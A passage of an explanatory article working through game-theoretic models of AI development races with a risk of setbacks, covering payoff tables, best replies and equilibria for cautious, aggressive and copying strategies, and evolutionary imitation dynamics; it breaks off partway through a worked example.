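# Cautious, aggressive and copying strategies in AI development races with a risk of setbacks

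## What is an AI development race with setback risk?

An AI development race is a contest between two or more developers, usually companies or states, to be first with a powerful AI system. Each can go faster by doing less safety work, and each knows that the others can too. Economists and computer scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In a simple version, two developers repeatedly choose between slower, safe work and faster, unsafe work. A developer that chooses unsafe work risks a setback, an event at the end of the race that wipes out its earnings.

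A developer in such a race might always work safely, always cut corners, or copy the rival's last move. The question is which of these strategies earns the most as the risk of a setback grows.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one obstacle is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

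### Where the model comes from

Formal models of this problem go back more than a decade. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, described teams that skimp on safety precautions to finish first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as a repeated game in which developers choose between Safe and Unsafe in every round and can react to each other. The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, opens with the caution that belief in a race can bring one about, whether or not one already exists.

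The running example below comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which adapts the 2019 model so that pairs of people can play it for money. It keeps the two actions and their speeds, but the players no longer know how long the race will last.

### The rules

In each round both developers choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a developer forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each also earns something straight away, and the amount depends on both choices:

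| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These figures come from a simple market model. Each round, the two developers share 4 points of revenue in proportion to their speed, and a developer who plays Safe pays 1 point for safety work. Two Safe developers each take 2 and pay 1, leaving 1. If only one plays Unsafe, it takes 1.5/2.5 of the revenue, or 2.4, while its rival takes 1.6 and pays 1, leaving 0.6. Two Unsafe developers each take 2 and pay nothing.

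The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends. The average length is nine rounds (Fernández Domingos and Han told their players the average was ten, an arithmetic error they later corrected), but one race in five ends after five rounds and about one in four goes beyond ten. Players don't know which round will be the last, so they can't plan to speed up in it.

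When the race ends, the developer with more steps gets a prize of 100 points. If the developers are tied, each gets 50. The prize matters far more than the round payoffs, since even nine rounds at the best rate of 2.4 total only 21.6.

Then comes the setback. Let p stand for the maximum setback risk, which is the probability of a setback for a winner who played Unsafe in every round. For anyone else who wins or ties,

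setback risk = p × (number of Unsafe rounds ÷ total number of rounds).

Fernández Domingos and Han used three values of p: 10%, 60% and 90%. A winner who suffers the setback loses both the prize and its round earnings, and the prize does not pass to the rival. A developer who finishes behind faces no risk of a setback and keeps its round earnings, however often it played Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, who later ran the same game with language models, stress in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that both developers build up risk, but only one who finishes first or level has to face it. This is a strong assumption, because outside the game a company that cuts corners and still comes second can also have an accident.

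A Safe round gives 1 step and an Unsafe round gives 1.5, so a developer's final progress is the number of rounds plus half the number of its Unsafe rounds. The winner is therefore always the developer that played Unsafe more often, regardless of the order of the moves, and nobody can win outright without taking some risk. Developers can share the prize without risk only if both play Safe in every round, in which case each gets 50 points.

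A single draw at the end of the race determines whether the winner suffers a setback, so p is not a risk per round. The larger the winner's share of Safe rounds, the lower the chance of a setback. With p at 60%, one Unsafe round gives the winner a 12% chance of a setback in a five-round race, but less than 7% in a nine-round race.

### A five-round race worked by hand

Suppose that p is 60% and that the race happens to stop after round five. Call the developers A and B.

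| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Total | 3 Unsafe, 6.5 steps | 2 Unsafe, 6 steps | 8.4 | 6.6 |

A is half a step ahead and wins the prize, which brings its total to 108.4 points. But A played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its setback risk is 0.6 × 3/5, or 36%. It has a 64% chance of keeping its 108.4 points and otherwise gets nothing. B played Unsafe twice and gets 6.6 points for certain.

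To compare such gambles, game theorists use the expected payoff, which is the average result over many repetitions: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up. For A that is 0.64 × 108.4, or about 69.4. (This measure treats a sure 50 points and an even chance of 100 as equally good, which a cautious company might not.)

If A had played Safe in round four, both developers would have finished on 6 steps, with 7 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize. A's setback risk would have been 24% instead of 36%, but its expected payoff would have fallen to 0.76 × 57, or about 43.3. The game is difficult largely because a single Unsafe round can double a developer's prize by turning a tie into a win, while adding only a fraction of p to its risk.

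### Four strategies

In game theory a strategy is a complete plan, which specifies what to do at every point where a choice may come up. The number of possible plans for this race is enormous, so Fernández Domingos and Han studied four simple ones:

- Always safe (AS) plays Safe in every round.
- Always unsafe (AU) plays Unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally safe (CS) plays Safe first, then copies the rival's previous action.
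- Conditionally unsafe (CAS) plays Unsafe first, then copies the rival's previous action. The abbreviation comes from the name its authors use, "Conditionally Antisocial Safe".

Conditionally safe is the race version of tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games. Han and colleagues included it in 2019 together with the two unconditional plans. Fernández Domingos and Han later added the aggressive opening because many of their players began with Unsafe and only then started to react to the rival.

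Over five rounds, with S for Safe and U for Unsafe, the strategies produce these races:

| Pairing | First developer | Second developer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS and AS | S S S S S | S S S S S | level |
| AS and AU | S S S S S | U U U U U | AU by 2.5 steps |
| AS and CS | S S S S S | S S S S S | level |
| AS and CAS | S S S S S | U S S S S | CAS by 0.5 |
| AU and AU | U U U U U | U U U U U | level |
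| AU and CS | U U U U U | S U U U U | AU by 0.5 |
| AU and CAS | U U U U U | U U U U U | level |
| CS and CS | S S S S S | S S S S S | level |
| CS and CAS | S U S U S | U S U S U | CAS by 0.5 |
| CAS and CAS | U U U U U | U U U U U | level |

Several pairings produce identical moves. If two developers play Safe throughout, an observer can't tell whether they are unconditionally safe or copying each other. Similarly, always unsafe and conditionally unsafe developers make the same moves whenever they meet each other or their own kind. By contrast, when CS meets CAS, each copies the other's last move, so they play opposite moves and swap every round. CAS leads after every odd round and the two are level after every even one, so the result depends on when the race stops.

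A developer that copies finishes within half a step of its rival, whatever strategy the rival uses. A conditionally safe developer has made as many Unsafe moves as its rival had made one round earlier. It therefore finishes level if the rival's last move was Safe and half a step behind if that move was Unsafe, so it never wins outright. A conditionally unsafe developer gains half a step from its extra Unsafe move at the start, so it finishes level or half a step ahead and never loses.

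Neither copying strategy depends on the score, although the players in the experiment could see it. Fernández Domingos and Han treat CS and CAS as rough approximations of more complex behaviour in which a developer takes more risks when it falls behind.

### Best replies, equilibrium and the Deadlock game

A best reply is the strategy that earns a developer the most, given what the rival is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result, and a game can have more than one equilibrium. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both settling for a hare. The definition alone doesn't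 determine which equilibrium the hunters will reach.

The textbook case of a bad equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and people often describe AI races as one. A single round of this race has only half of the resemblance. Here are the round payoffs next to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the same encyclopedia article, with "cooperate" in the place of Safe and "defect" in the place of Unsafe:

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | One round of the race |
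|---|---|---|
| Player defects, rival cooperates | 3 | 2.4 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |
| Player cooperates, rival defects | 0 | 0.6 |

In both games, the selfish move gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the race, Unsafe earns 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one, so mutual Unsafe play is the only equilibrium of a single round. The games differ in the two middle rows. Prisoners face a dilemma because they end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate, whereas two developers earn 2 each if both play Unsafe and only 1 each if both play Safe. Game theorists call a game with this payoff ordering Deadlock. It poses no problem for the players, because the selfish move also serves their shared interest.

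The risk at the end of the race is what can turn this around. Take the average race of nine rounds. Two always safe developers tie, so each gets 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, 59 in all, and p does not matter. Two always unsafe developers also tie, with 50 from the prize and 18 from the rounds, but each keeps these 68 points only with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when

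59 > 68 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above about 13.2%.

At p = 10% the unsafe pair still does slightly better, with 61.2 points each. At 60% each developer in the pair gets 27.2, and at 90% only 6.8. Fernández Domingos and Han argue that above the threshold, the race as a whole becomes a social dilemma even though no single round is one. Unsafe still earns more points in each round, but two developers who always choose it end up with fewer points than two who never do.

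Unsafe dominates Safe in the table of round payoffs, but that table leaves out both the prize and the setback. Over the whole race, an extra Unsafe round may win the prize, only add risk to a prize already won, or make no difference to a developer who is going to lose anyway. Finding the best reply to a particular rival's strategy therefore requires adding up payoffs over the entire race, for a particular p.

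### What the model leaves out

The game is deliberately small, and some of the omissions affect how far its lessons travel.

Developers in this model have only two speeds, Safe and Unsafe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any pace from a full pause to full speed and change it at any moment. The restriction to two speeds matters less than it might seem, because a developer can choose an intermediate level of risk by mixing Safe and Unsafe rounds.

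The model also leaves out secrecy, which is a more serious gap. Players see each other's action, earnings, accumulated risk and progress after every round, and copying strategies depend on this information. Real laboratories can keep their best systems secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, the danger is greater when teams know more about each other. The results probably differ because those teams choose their level of safety only once. Knowing about a rival can increase their temptation to cut safety, but they cannot threaten to respond later, as they could in a repeated race.

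Developers can also choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it may also reveal the laboratory's progress to a competitor, which may then speed up. This cannot happen when all information is already public.

In the 2026 game, the players know the risk p from the start, and it stays the same however advanced the technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold rises steadily as research advances, and there is no danger while the leading system is at or below it. Above the threshold, the danger depends on how far the system exceeds it, so waiting makes the world safer by giving the threshold time to rise. A Safe round in the 2026 game lowers the chance of a setback only for the developer who plays it.

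Finally, the setback hurts only the developer who suffers it. Ding's accident and Fudenberg and Koh's disaster harm both firms, and Han and colleagues also examined a version in which the rival loses part of its earnings. But even these models mainly count the firms' losses. The 2026 game gives the public no payoff, so its finding that mutual Unsafe play comes out ahead at a p of 10% applies only to the two developers. People outside the race would bear some of the harm from a real accident and win no prize, so they might want both developers to play Safe at a much lower risk than that.

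## Which strategy earns most against each kind of rival?

The four strategies give sixteen combinations of a developer's strategy and its rival's. The table shows what a developer using the strategy on the left can expect to earn over the whole race when its rival uses the strategy at the top. The maximum setback risk p is written as a fraction, so 0.6 means 60%.

| | against AS | against AU | against CS | against CAS |
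|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| AU earns | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) | 118.4 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |
| CS earns | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 35.2 − 14.3p |
| CAS earns | 110.4 − 14.4p | 68 × (1 − p) | 91.8 − 50.2p | 68 × (1 − p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han give formulas for the four pairings of always safe and always unsafe. For each of the other twelve, they simulated 10,000 races and averaged the payoffs. But the moves in every pairing follow a fixed pattern, so all sixteen payoffs can be calculated exactly from the rules.

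### Where the entries come from

The average race length of nine rounds is enough to calculate several entries. An always unsafe developer facing an always safe one earns 2.4 points a round, or 21.6 in total, and wins the 100-point prize. It keeps the resulting 121.6 points with probability 1 − p. Its rival earns 0.6 a round, or 5.4 in total, and the setback doesn't affect it because it finished behind.

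Against an always unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer plays safe in round one and then copies its rival's unsafe choice. It earns 0.6 in the first round and 2 in each remaining round. There are eight remaining rounds on average, so its average total is 16.6. It finishes half a step behind, so it gets no prize and faces no draw for a setback.

A conditionally unsafe developer facing an always safe one plays Unsafe once, in round one, and Safe from then on. In a race of W rounds it earns 2.4, then 1 in each of the other W − 1 rounds, then the prize: W + 101.4 points, or 110.4 on average. Its setback risk is only p/W. The expected loss is therefore

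(p/W) × (W + 101.4) = p × (1 + 101.4/W).

The average of 1/W is about 0.132. (That is more than 1/9, because short races pull it up.) The loss comes to about 14.4p.

When a conditionally safe developer races a conditionally unsafe one, the two swap moves every round. The conditionally unsafe developer takes the whole prize if the race stops on an odd round, and the two split it if the race stops on an even one.

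*Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (Ramazi and Cao, 2019) studies the same four strategies in a different repeated game and finds the same alternation. The number of rounds in that game is fixed in advance, so it is clear from the start who will get the extra good round. In the race, this depends on chance because the number of rounds is random. The probability that it is odd is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.64² + … = 5/9.

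For the conditionally safe developer, odd races last 8.6 rounds on average and bring in about 11.9 points, with no prize and no risk. Even races last 9.6 rounds on average and bring in about 64.3 points including half the prize. It has then played Unsafe in exactly half the rounds, so its risk is p/2. Together:

5/9 × 11.9 + 4/9 × 64.3 × (1 − p/2) ≈ 35.2 − 14.3p.

By the same steps, the conditionally unsafe developer earns 91.8 − 50.2p. It wins outright slightly more often than it ties, but it has played Unsafe in at least half of the rounds and always faces the random draw for a setback.

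Game theorists know this alternation as a weakness of tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it starts only after a mistake. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how two tit-for-tat players in a noisy setting can get stuck with one cooperating while the other defects, swapping roles each round, with little hope of escape. In the race, it can start without a mistake if one copier opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

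### Best replies at 10%, 60% and 90%

Here are the payoffs at the three risk levels of the experiment, with the best reply to each rival in bold.

| Risk | Developer plays | against AS | against AU | against CS | against CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AS | 59.0 | 5.4 | 59.0 | 8.6 |
| | AU | **109.4** | **61.2** | **106.6** | **61.2** |
| | CS | 59.0 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 33.8 |
| | CAS | 109.0 | **61.2** | 86.8 | **61.2** |
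| 60% | AS | 59.0 | 5.4 | 59.0 | 8.6 |
| | AU | 48.6 | **27.2** | 47.4 | **27.2** |
| | CS | 59.0 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 26.6 |
| | CAS | **101.8** | **27.2** | **61.6** | **27.2** |
| 90% | AS | 59.0 | 5.4 | **59.0** | 8.6 |
| | AU | 12.2 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| | CS | 59.0 | **16.6** | **59.0** | **22.4** |
| | CAS | **97.4** | 6.8 | 46.6 | 6.8 |

When the setback risk p is 10%, always unsafe earns the most against every rival, although conditionally unsafe ties with it against the two rivals that open with Unsafe. Against an always safe rival, always unsafe leads by less than half a point, and that lead disappears once p exceeds about 10.4%. One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that never responds, and each further one adds to the risk of losing the prize.

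A conditionally safe rival is harder to stay ahead of, because it catches up whenever the leader goes back to Safe. A player can be sure of beating it only by continuing to play Unsafe, which is worth doing until p reaches about 39%. Above that, conditionally unsafe earns more, even though it wins only the races that stop on an odd round.

When the risk of a setback reaches 60%, conditionally unsafe is the best reply, or ties for best, against all four kinds of rival, but two of its margins are small. It earns 61.6 against a conditionally safe rival, where safe play would earn 59. Against another conditionally unsafe developer it earns 27.2, where conditionally safe play would earn 26.6. That 0.6-point gap isn't much larger than the sampling error of a 10,000-race simulation, but the exact calculation confirms the ranking that Fernández Domingos and Han report.

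At a 90% risk of a setback, conditionally safe becomes the best strategy against both rivals that open with Unsafe, and it ties for best against another conditionally safe player. It is not the best against an always safe rival, against whom a single Unsafe move still earns 97.4 points.

### Always safe and always unsafe on their own

Suppose first that developers can't react to each other, so that only the two unconditional strategies are available. A developer whose rival always plays Unsafe gets 68 × (1 − p) by doing the same and 5.4 by playing Safe. Unsafe is the better reply until

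p = 1 − 5.4/68 ≈ 0.921.

If the rival always plays Safe, joining it earns 59 and racing ahead earns 121.6 × (1 − p). Safe becomes the better reply from

p = 1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 0.515.

When the risk of a setback is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both developers to play Unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to play Safe. Between those values, both outcomes are stable because each developer does best by matching the other.

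When payoffs are added up over the whole race, the type of game depends on the risk of a setback. Up to 13.2%, it is a Deadlock, like the single round. From 13.2% to 51.5%, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, but both developers would earn more if both stayed safe. Between 51.5% and 92.1% it is a stag hunt, and above 92.1% Safe is best whatever the rival does. None of the three risks in the experiment falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma range. The two unconditional strategies form a Deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%.

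The two stag hunts differ greatly in how much a developer must trust its rival, though. At 60%, a developer choosing between the two strategies should play Safe only if it thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe too, while at 90%, a likelihood of 3% is enough. A developer that wrongly trusts its rival at 90% loses very few points, because it could expect only 6.8 points from being unsafe against an unsafe rival.

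### Adding the two copying strategies

With all four strategies available, Fernández Domingos and Han look for symmetric equilibria, in which both developers use the same strategy. They find two at 10% and 60% risk, the always unsafe and conditionally unsafe strategies. At 90% risk, the only symmetric equilibrium is the conditionally safe strategy. The formulas in the first table give the results between those levels.

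Take a population in which everybody is always unsafe. Each member earns 68 × (1 − p), and someone who switches to conditionally safe earns 16.6. Switching pays once p exceeds 1 − 16.6/68, or about 0.76. In a population of conditionally unsafe developers the members earn the same 68 × (1 − p), but the switcher earns 35.2 − 14.3p, which is more once p exceeds about 0.61. And in a conditionally safe population, where everyone earns 59, switching to conditionally unsafe pays 91.8 − 50.2p. That stops being an improvement at about 0.65. (Always unsafe stops being one earlier, at about 0.50.)

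| Maximum setback risk | Symmetric equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 61% | AU and CAS |
| 61% to 65% | AU |
| 65% to 76% | AU and CS |
| above 76% | CS |

Between 61% and 65%, the best reply to a conditionally safe rival is to be conditionally unsafe, and vice versa. One developer of each type is therefore also an equilibrium, but the payoffs are unequal. At 63%, the conditionally unsafe developer expects about 60 points and the conditionally safe one about 26. The payoffs for these two strategies have the same order as in the snowdrift game that Ramazi and Cao study, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

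When the risk of a setback is between 65% and 76%, payoffs alone don't determine whether developers end up reckless or careful, because developers in either group have no reason to switch. The outcome for a population of imitators would depend on how imitation works.

### Why always safe is never an equilibrium

When all developers always play Safe, each earns 59 points at every level of risk. A newcomer who plays Unsafe in the first round and then copies its rivals wins every race by half a step. Its setback risk is p divided by the number of rounds, which is at most a fifth of p. Even if p were 100%, the newcomer would average 96 points.

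Even when the risk is raised, always safe developers can't keep out a rival that plays Unsafe once and then plays Safe, because the chance of a setback depends on the share of Unsafe rounds, while the prize depends only on who is ahead. An always unsafe rival is easy to deter, since at a 90% risk it would earn only 12.2 points against an always safe developer.

Against a conditionally safe rival at 90%, an always safe developer earns 59 and a conditionally unsafe one earns 46.6. Fernández Domingos and Han's claim that conditionally unsafe "strictly dominates" always safe is therefore too strong, because in game theory this means that it earns more against every possible rival. Their argument is correct for a population of only always safe developers, which is all they need to rule out the equilibrium.

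The better argument against always safe is that conditionally safe earns at least as much against every rival in this set, at any p. The two strategies earn the same against each other and against their own kind. Against an always unsafe rival, conditionally safe earns 16.6 and always safe earns 5.4. Against a conditionally unsafe rival, conditionally safe earns at least 20.9 and always safe earns 8.6.

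This weakness of unconditional cooperation comes from the payoffs of the race and doesn't hold in every game. In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Ramazi and Cao found that, of the four types, only unconditional cooperators can always survive from some starting mix of the population, whatever the exact payoffs. In the race, a developer who stays safe while the rival speeds ahead gives up both the prize and most of the revenue, so staying safe is better than speeding up too only when p is above 92%.

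### The advantage of finishing just behind

Conditionally safe, the copying strategy, does well against an always unsafe rival at high risk because it loses the race. It plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe in every later one, which leaves it half a step behind for good and spares it the setback draw. It therefore keeps its 16.6 points for certain, whereas at 90% risk a developer who stayed level by playing Unsafe throughout could expect only 6.8.

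A conditionally safe developer does better against a conditionally unsafe rival than against an always unsafe one, because the conditionally unsafe rival also copies. That rival answers the developer's Safe opening with Safe in round two, which lets the developer catch up, and in four races out of nine the two finish level and share the prize. An always unsafe rival never gives the developer that chance. The conditionally safe strategy can therefore enter a conditionally unsafe population once the risk of a setback reaches 61%, but it needs a risk of 76% to enter an always unsafe one.

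Against a rival who plays Unsafe from the start, conditionally unsafe and always unsafe make the same moves in every round, because both open with Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say instead that the two strategies differ in the first round only, and they call that round irrelevant to the payoffs. The first round does matter, because it puts the conditionally safe developer half a step behind.

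They also conclude that either all four pairings of the two unsafe openers are equilibria or none are. This is right at 10%, 60% and 90%, but between 61% and 76%, two always unsafe developers are in equilibrium and two conditionally unsafe ones are not. The two strategies play identically against each other but respond differently to a rival that opens with Safe.

The advantage of finishing behind depends on the rule that losers never face the draw, however many Unsafe rounds they have played. This rule is also why conditionally safe is the only equilibrium at 90%. If the runner-up also faced a draw based on its own Unsafe rounds, leaving aside any harm that a winner's setback might do to others, a conditionally safe developer facing an always unsafe one at 90% would expect to keep only about 3.3 of its 16.6 points. Against the same rival, always safe would earn 5.4 and always unsafe 6.8,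 so mutual Unsafe play would be an equilibrium again.

### How firm is the conditionally safe equilibrium?

In a strict equilibrium, any developer who switches strategy earns less. The conditionally safe equilibrium is not strict, because a developer who switches from conditionally safe to always safe makes the same moves and still earns 59. The payoffs therefore don't prevent always safe developers from becoming more common by chance.

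Unconditional developers are easier to exploit than copying ones. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe how this can lead to what they call an indirect invasion. In a population playing tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can spread by exploiting them, even though defectors could not have beaten tit-for-tat alone. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be upset by an indirect invasion, so we should expect populations to cycle between cooperation and defection.

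Conditionally unsafe developers can outearn a mix of conditionally safe and always safe developers if enough of them are always safe. The safe developers earn 59 against each other. When the risk of a setback is 90%, a conditionally unsafe developer earns 46.6 against a conditionally safe rival and 97.4 against an always safe one, so it does better than the safe developers once about a quarter of them are always safe. At a 70% risk, about 5% is enough. Always unsafe developers can't outearn the safe developers at either risk, because they earn less than 59 against both types.

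The always unsafe equilibrium is also vulnerable to drift. Conditionally unsafe developers can become more common in it by chance because they make the same moves as the always unsafe residents. At 70%, once they make up about 44% of the population, a conditionally safe newcomer earns more than the residents and can spread.

The choice of these four strategies also matters, because being an equilibrium means only that none of the listed alternatives does better. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that hand-picked lists can distort results. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model with only unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat overestimates how much cooperation will evolve. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity as a check. They also want models to reflect observed behaviour, which supports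 Fernández Domingos and Han's choice, since they selected their strategies after seeing how people played.

A strategy that reacts only to the rival's last move must specify how to open, how to respond to a Safe move and how to respond to an Unsafe one. Each has two options, so there are eight such strategies, and the race model includes four of them. Adding the other four under the same rules changes one result, which is that conditionally unsafe is no longer an equilibrium at 60% risk. A developer that plays Safe once and Unsafe ever after earns about 31.9 against it, compared with the 27.2 that conditionally unsafe developers earn against each other. Always unsafe remains an equilibrium at 10% and 60% risk. Conditionally safe remains one at 90%, because even the best of the added strategies, which plays Unsafe once and then always Safe, earns only about 53 against it.

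Against a player that opens with Safe and then always plays Unsafe, a conditionally unsafe rival copies the Safe opening and so gives up its early lead. The two finish level, and the player has one fewer Unsafe round adding to its risk of a setback than if it had opened with Unsafe. This strategy is worth including, though it may look odd, because García and Traulsen mention that its equivalent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating once and then always defecting, can become about as common as unconditional defection.

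A more serious problem for conditionally safe is that an opponent can exploit it by counting rounds. The opponent plays Safe in every round except the fifth, the first after which the race can end. If the race stops there, the opponent wins before the conditionally safe developer can respond, and the winner's 106.4 points face a setback risk of only p/5. If the race continues, the conditionally safe developer copies the Unsafe move in round six and the two finish level. At 90%, this plan earns about 61.3 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

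The gain is small, but it persists at higher risk. Even at a p of 100%, the plan would earn 60.3. A developer who copies punishes an Unsafe move one round late, so a rival who waits to play Unsafe until the race might end may escape the punishment. Conditionally safe is therefore not an equilibrium of the full game that people in the experiment played, at any level of risk, although it is an equilibrium among the four simple strategies and among all eight that react only to the last move.

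## Which strategies does evolutionary game theory predict will spread?

A strategy is an equilibrium if it would last once everybody used it, but there can be more than one. When the maximum setback risk p is 70%, for example, always unsafe (AU) and conditionally safe (CS) are both equilibria among the four strategies. To predict which strategy a population would arrive at, evolutionary game theory follows the population over time as successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out.

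### Why model developers as imitators?

Classical game theory assumes that players work out their best strategy and know that their rivals are doing the same. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that this is often unrealistic even with two players, because A has to think about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price developed a version for biology that doesn't require players to reason. In their theory, animals inherit their strategies, and those whose strategies have higher payoffs leave more offspring.

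The same mathematics applies to people or companies that copy each other, as when a developer adopts the strategy of another that is doing better. Copying only requires seeing other developers' results, whereas calculating a best reply in the race requires averaging payoffs over races of random length for every possible rival.

This approach needs a population. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes 100 development teams that start with randomly chosen strategies. But only a few companies work at the frontier of AI, and they may run the decisive race only once. The predictions are therefore better evidence about which strategies the payoffs favour than about what any particular company will do.

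### The imitation rule

The model has Z developers, each using one strategy, and everyone is equally likely to race against everyone else. Suppose that k of them use strategy A and the rest use B. An A developer has k − 1 possible rivals of its own kind and Z − k of the other, so its average payoff is

P(A) = [(k − 1) × (A's payoff against A) + (Z − k) × (A's payoff against B)] ÷ (Z − 1).

The payoffs in this formula are the expected payoffs of the race, so imitators in the model compare long-run averages and aren't misled by a reckless developer who happened to escape a setback. Real companies would see only the outcome, so they could be misled.

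At each step, the model picks two developers at random. The first compares its payoff with the second's and copies the second's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the second developer's payoff minus the first's. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took this formula from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. Here β is the selection strength, which sets how strongly differences in payoff decide who gets copied:

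| Selection strength β | Other earns 1 point more | Other earns 10 points more | Other earns 50 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 0, a developer copies another with probability one half, whatever each earns, while at β = 2 developers almost never copy someone who earns clearly less than they do. How strongly a given β favours higher earners depends on the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. Han and colleagues use payoffs per round in their 2019 model, while Fernández Domingos and Han use payoffs for the whole race, so the values of β in the two models are not directly comparable.

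Another imitation rule is the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) contrasts this with the rule above, which picks both players at random and then compares them, so a player can keep its old strategy.

Imitation can only spread strategies that some developer already uses, so the model adds mutation. With probability μ, a developer picks a strategy at random instead of imitating.

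### The chance that one newcomer takes over

Suppose one developer uses strategy A and the other Z − 1 use B. Without further mutation, random copying continues until everyone uses A or nobody does. The probability that everyone ends up using A is called A's fixation probability.

Traulsen and Hauert derive it by following the number of A developers as it moves up or down by one. Let r(k) be the probability of losing an A developer divided by the probability of gaining one, when there are k of them. Under the imitation rule this ratio is simply

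r(k) = exp(−β × [P(A) − P(B)]).

The chance of an eventual takeover starting from k developers must equal the average of the chances one step later. It follows that going from k to k + 1 developers raises the chance by r(k) times as much as going from k − 1 to k did. All these increases together must add up to 1, because the chance is 0 with no A developers and 1 when everyone uses A. This gives the first increase, which is the chance for a single newcomer:

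fixation probability = 1 ÷ [1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)…r(Z − 1)].

If payoffs don't matter, every r is 1 and the result is 1/Z, because each of the Z developers is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone ends up using. In a population of 100, a newcomer with no advantage takes over once in a hundred attempts on average, and even one with a disadvantage has some chance.

### The stationary distribution

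Mutation keeps introducing players with other strategies, so the population never settles permanently on one mix of strategies. But over a long enough period, the share of time it spends with each mix becomes stable. Game theorists call these shares the stationary distribution. In the predictions below, the "most common strategy" is the one that is most common under this distribution.

With 100 developers and four strategies, there are 176,851 possible mixes. A common shortcut is to assume that mutation is very rare. As *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) explains, each mutant strategy then either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so it is enough to track moves between populations that use a single strategy, of which the race has only four. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) proves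 that the true distribution approaches the simplified one as mutation becomes rarer, extending an earlier result to games in which players have different roles.

Han and colleagues use the shortcut. Fernández Domingos and Han allow more mutation, so three or four strategies can be present at once, and this affects their results.

### A population of three

A population of three developers shows how the steps fit together. Each developer is either always safe (AS) or always unsafe (AU), the risk p is 60%, and β = 0.01. When two AS developers meet, they earn 59 each, while two AU developers earn 27.2 each. When an AS developer meets an AU developer, AS earns 5.4 and AU earns 48.6.

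| Mix | AS earns | AU earns | AS minus AU | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AS, 2 AU | 5.4 | 37.9 | −32.5 | 1.38 |
| 2 AS, 1 AU | 32.2 | 48.6 | −16.4 | 1.18 |

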